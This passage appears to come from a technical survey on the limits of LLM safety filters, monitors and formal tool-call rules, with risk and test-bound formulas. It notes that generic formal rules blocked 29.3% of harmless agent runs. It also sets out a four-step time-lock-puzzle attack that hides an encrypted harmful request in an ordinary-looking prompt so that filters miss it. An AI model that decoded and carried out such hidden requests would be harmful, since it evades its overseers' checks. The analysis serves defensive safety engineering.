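Filtering can also make classifier errors more common among the accepted texts. Suppose a model under attack has 1,000 possible continuations, 900 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and accepts all the safe ones. It accepts 45 harmful texts and 100 safe ones. If the filter picks from these at random, 31% of its outputs are harmful, even though all of its outputs satisfy the theorem.

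Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth stand-in for a classifier is never off by more than $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ on the stand-in guarantees a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ on the original. The same reasoning would apply to harm if someone could bound the gap between the score and actual harm for every text. For the question about unstable chemicals, that would mean showing that no wording of the dangerous details gets a low score.

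*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents its decoding method as the first with a theoretical guarantee of "almost sure" safety, which means safety with probability one. Such a guarantee accounts for the randomness of generation but still depends on a definition of safety that software can compute.

### Limits on outside filters

Better classifiers may not close this gap for every model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models defeat every prompt filter that runs much faster than they do. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. For example, computing

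$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

takes $t$ squarings, one after another. Someone who knows the two prime factors of $n$ can take a shortcut. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution.
2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt, using the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers that normally decide each word. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt looks ordinary.
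3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.
4. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even much slower filters fail. Filters that rewrite prompts have a similar limit. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, an attacker can build prompts whose harmful effect also survives that kind of edit.

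Output filters have more information, but Ball and colleagues also construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even one that runs longer than the model. Here the harm itself depends on a puzzle hidden in the output. They compare such an output to a business plan whose harmful consequences are hard to foresee.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no filter works for every possible model. They acknowledge that the models they construct are contrived, and their results give no failure rate for any existing product. Still, a capable model can decode messages that a small classifier can't, and the proofs rely on this real imbalance.

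A separate prompt filter has to recognise a disguised request from the prompt alone. A monitor that reads the response has another chance to catch it if the model answers in plain language, but an attacker can ask for a coded answer too. The theorems don't cover a model's own refusals or monitors that read its activations, so they don't show whether these work.

### Rules that software can check exactly

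Harmful text is hard to define, but a developer can often write an exact rule for a tool call. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent tries to make a payment above a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm.

*Soteria* (2026) formally defines what it means to follow the rules. It records a run as a sequence of tool calls $a_1, \dots, a_k$, with their inputs and results. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the call (the precondition) and what should be true after it (the postcondition). A run is conformant if it satisfies every rule and every call meets its precondition. The definition doesn't require postconditions to hold, so a run can be conformant even if a payment service charges the wrong amount.

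A rule for the shopping agent might say that each payment must be at most $50 and that the user must already have confirmed the amount:

$$\forall i:\ a_i = \text{pay} \ \Rightarrow\ x_i \le 50 \ \wedge\ \exists j<i:\ \big(a_j = \text{confirm} \,\wedge\, x_j = x_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the amount in call $i$. Here the invariance argument works in full. An empty run breaks no rule, blocking a payment is always possible, and the software checks every call before running it. The rule therefore holds however badly the language model behaves, as long as the agent has no other way to pay and the log is accurate.

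But the rule lets one confirmation of $50 cover any number of $50 payments, so the agent could spend $500 without breaking it. To fix this, the builder would have to limit the total or make each confirmation valid only once.

Rules that require something to happen are harder to enforce than rules that forbid something. Blocking can prevent a forbidden payment, but it can't make a bank complete the second half of a transfer. A builder needs a recovery policy or a different tool to do that.

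*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of events into logic and enforces them while the model writes its tool calls. It achieved 100% conformance and 0% harm on several benchmarks. The enforcement should produce conformance by design, but the absence of harm is a test result, which shows that the rules covered the harms in those benchmarks. Agent-C can also have a language model write the rules from a company's policy, which saves work, but someone has to check the translation.

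Exact rules can also be too broad, so software can apply them perfectly and still stop legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline test in which generic formal rules fired on 29.3% of harmless agent runs.

### What clean tests establish

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each test and the tests are independent, it passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

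$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system has no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million requests. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with 30 attempts each, and some prompts are much riskier than others, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would give a bound of 3%. The bound also rises if the grader misses failures, from 0.1% to 0.15% if it catches only two-thirds of them.

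The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the tests. BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack on Gemma 2. If the 80 test behaviours count as independent cases, the bound on the attack success rate is 3.7%, yet the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. The calculation is still valid for the tested distribution, but an attacker who searches for failures is no longer drawing from it. Updates to the model, the monitor or the tools can also invalidate a bound.

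### Residual risk

A recovery system causes harm if the monitor misses a dangerous run, or if it catches the danger and recovery fails. Let $u$ be the share of runs that turn unsafe, $m$ the share of those that the monitor misses, and $f$ the share of detected cases in which recovery fails. The share of runs that end in harm is

$$R = u\,\big[m + (1-m)f\big].$$

If 5% of runs turn unsafe, the monitor misses 10% of those, and recovery fails in 20% of detected cases, then $0.05 \times (0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20) = 1.4\%$ of all runs stay unsafe. Varying each rate in the formula shows which improvement would help most.

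| Change | Runs that end in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| Monitor misses half as many | 1.2% |
| Recovery fails half as often | 0.95% |
| Monitor misses none | 1.0% |
| Recovery never fails | 0.5% |

The builder has to measure $f$ from the points where the monitor raises its alarm, because even a good recovery policy can fail if the warning comes late, as in the driving tests of the halting monitor. In this example, only 4.5% of runs reach recovery, so collecting 3,000 of them would take about 67,000 ordinary runs. Restarting from saved unsafe states is quicker, but those states have to resemble the ones the current system reaches.

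The formula leaves out harm from false alarms, such as a wrongly cancelled booking. A builder can include that harm by adding a term that multiplies the share of safe runs by the false-alarm rate and by the chance that an unnecessary recovery causes harm.

With early refusal alone, the corresponding risk is $u$ multiplied by the share of dangerous runs the system accepts. To match 1.4%, the system can accept up to 28% of them. Staying within that limit may be easy when the request reveals the danger, but impossible when the danger appears only after an agent opens a file.

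### The burden of proof for each strategy

The table shows the main claims a builder would need to support.

| Part of the safeguard | Early refusal | Recovery | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | A declined request produces no answer and no tool call | No text or action gets out before the monitor has passed it | Code review, logs or a proof about the software |
| Monitor | It recognises dangerous requests | It recognises danger at any point, early enough to act | Tests, including adaptive attacks |
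| Response to danger | A refusal contains nothing harmful | The recovery policy works from the states where alarms occur | Tests that start at real alarms |

Early refusal is easier to audit than mid-generation recovery because the model makes one decision per request, which a reviewer can replay. But evidence about that decision does not show what the model does after it accepts a request. A 500-token answer passes through 500 partial responses, and an error at any of them can affect safety.

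Verifying mid-generation recovery requires evidence about all the partial responses it might have to handle, and its parts depend on one another. A new monitor may raise alarms at different points, so the old success rate for recovery no longer applies. A new task model may reach states that neither the monitor nor the recovery procedure has handled before. Robotics engineers can sometimes change the main controller without verifying the safety filter again, when the safe set is proven to cover every action the controller might take. A learned monitor for text has no such proof.
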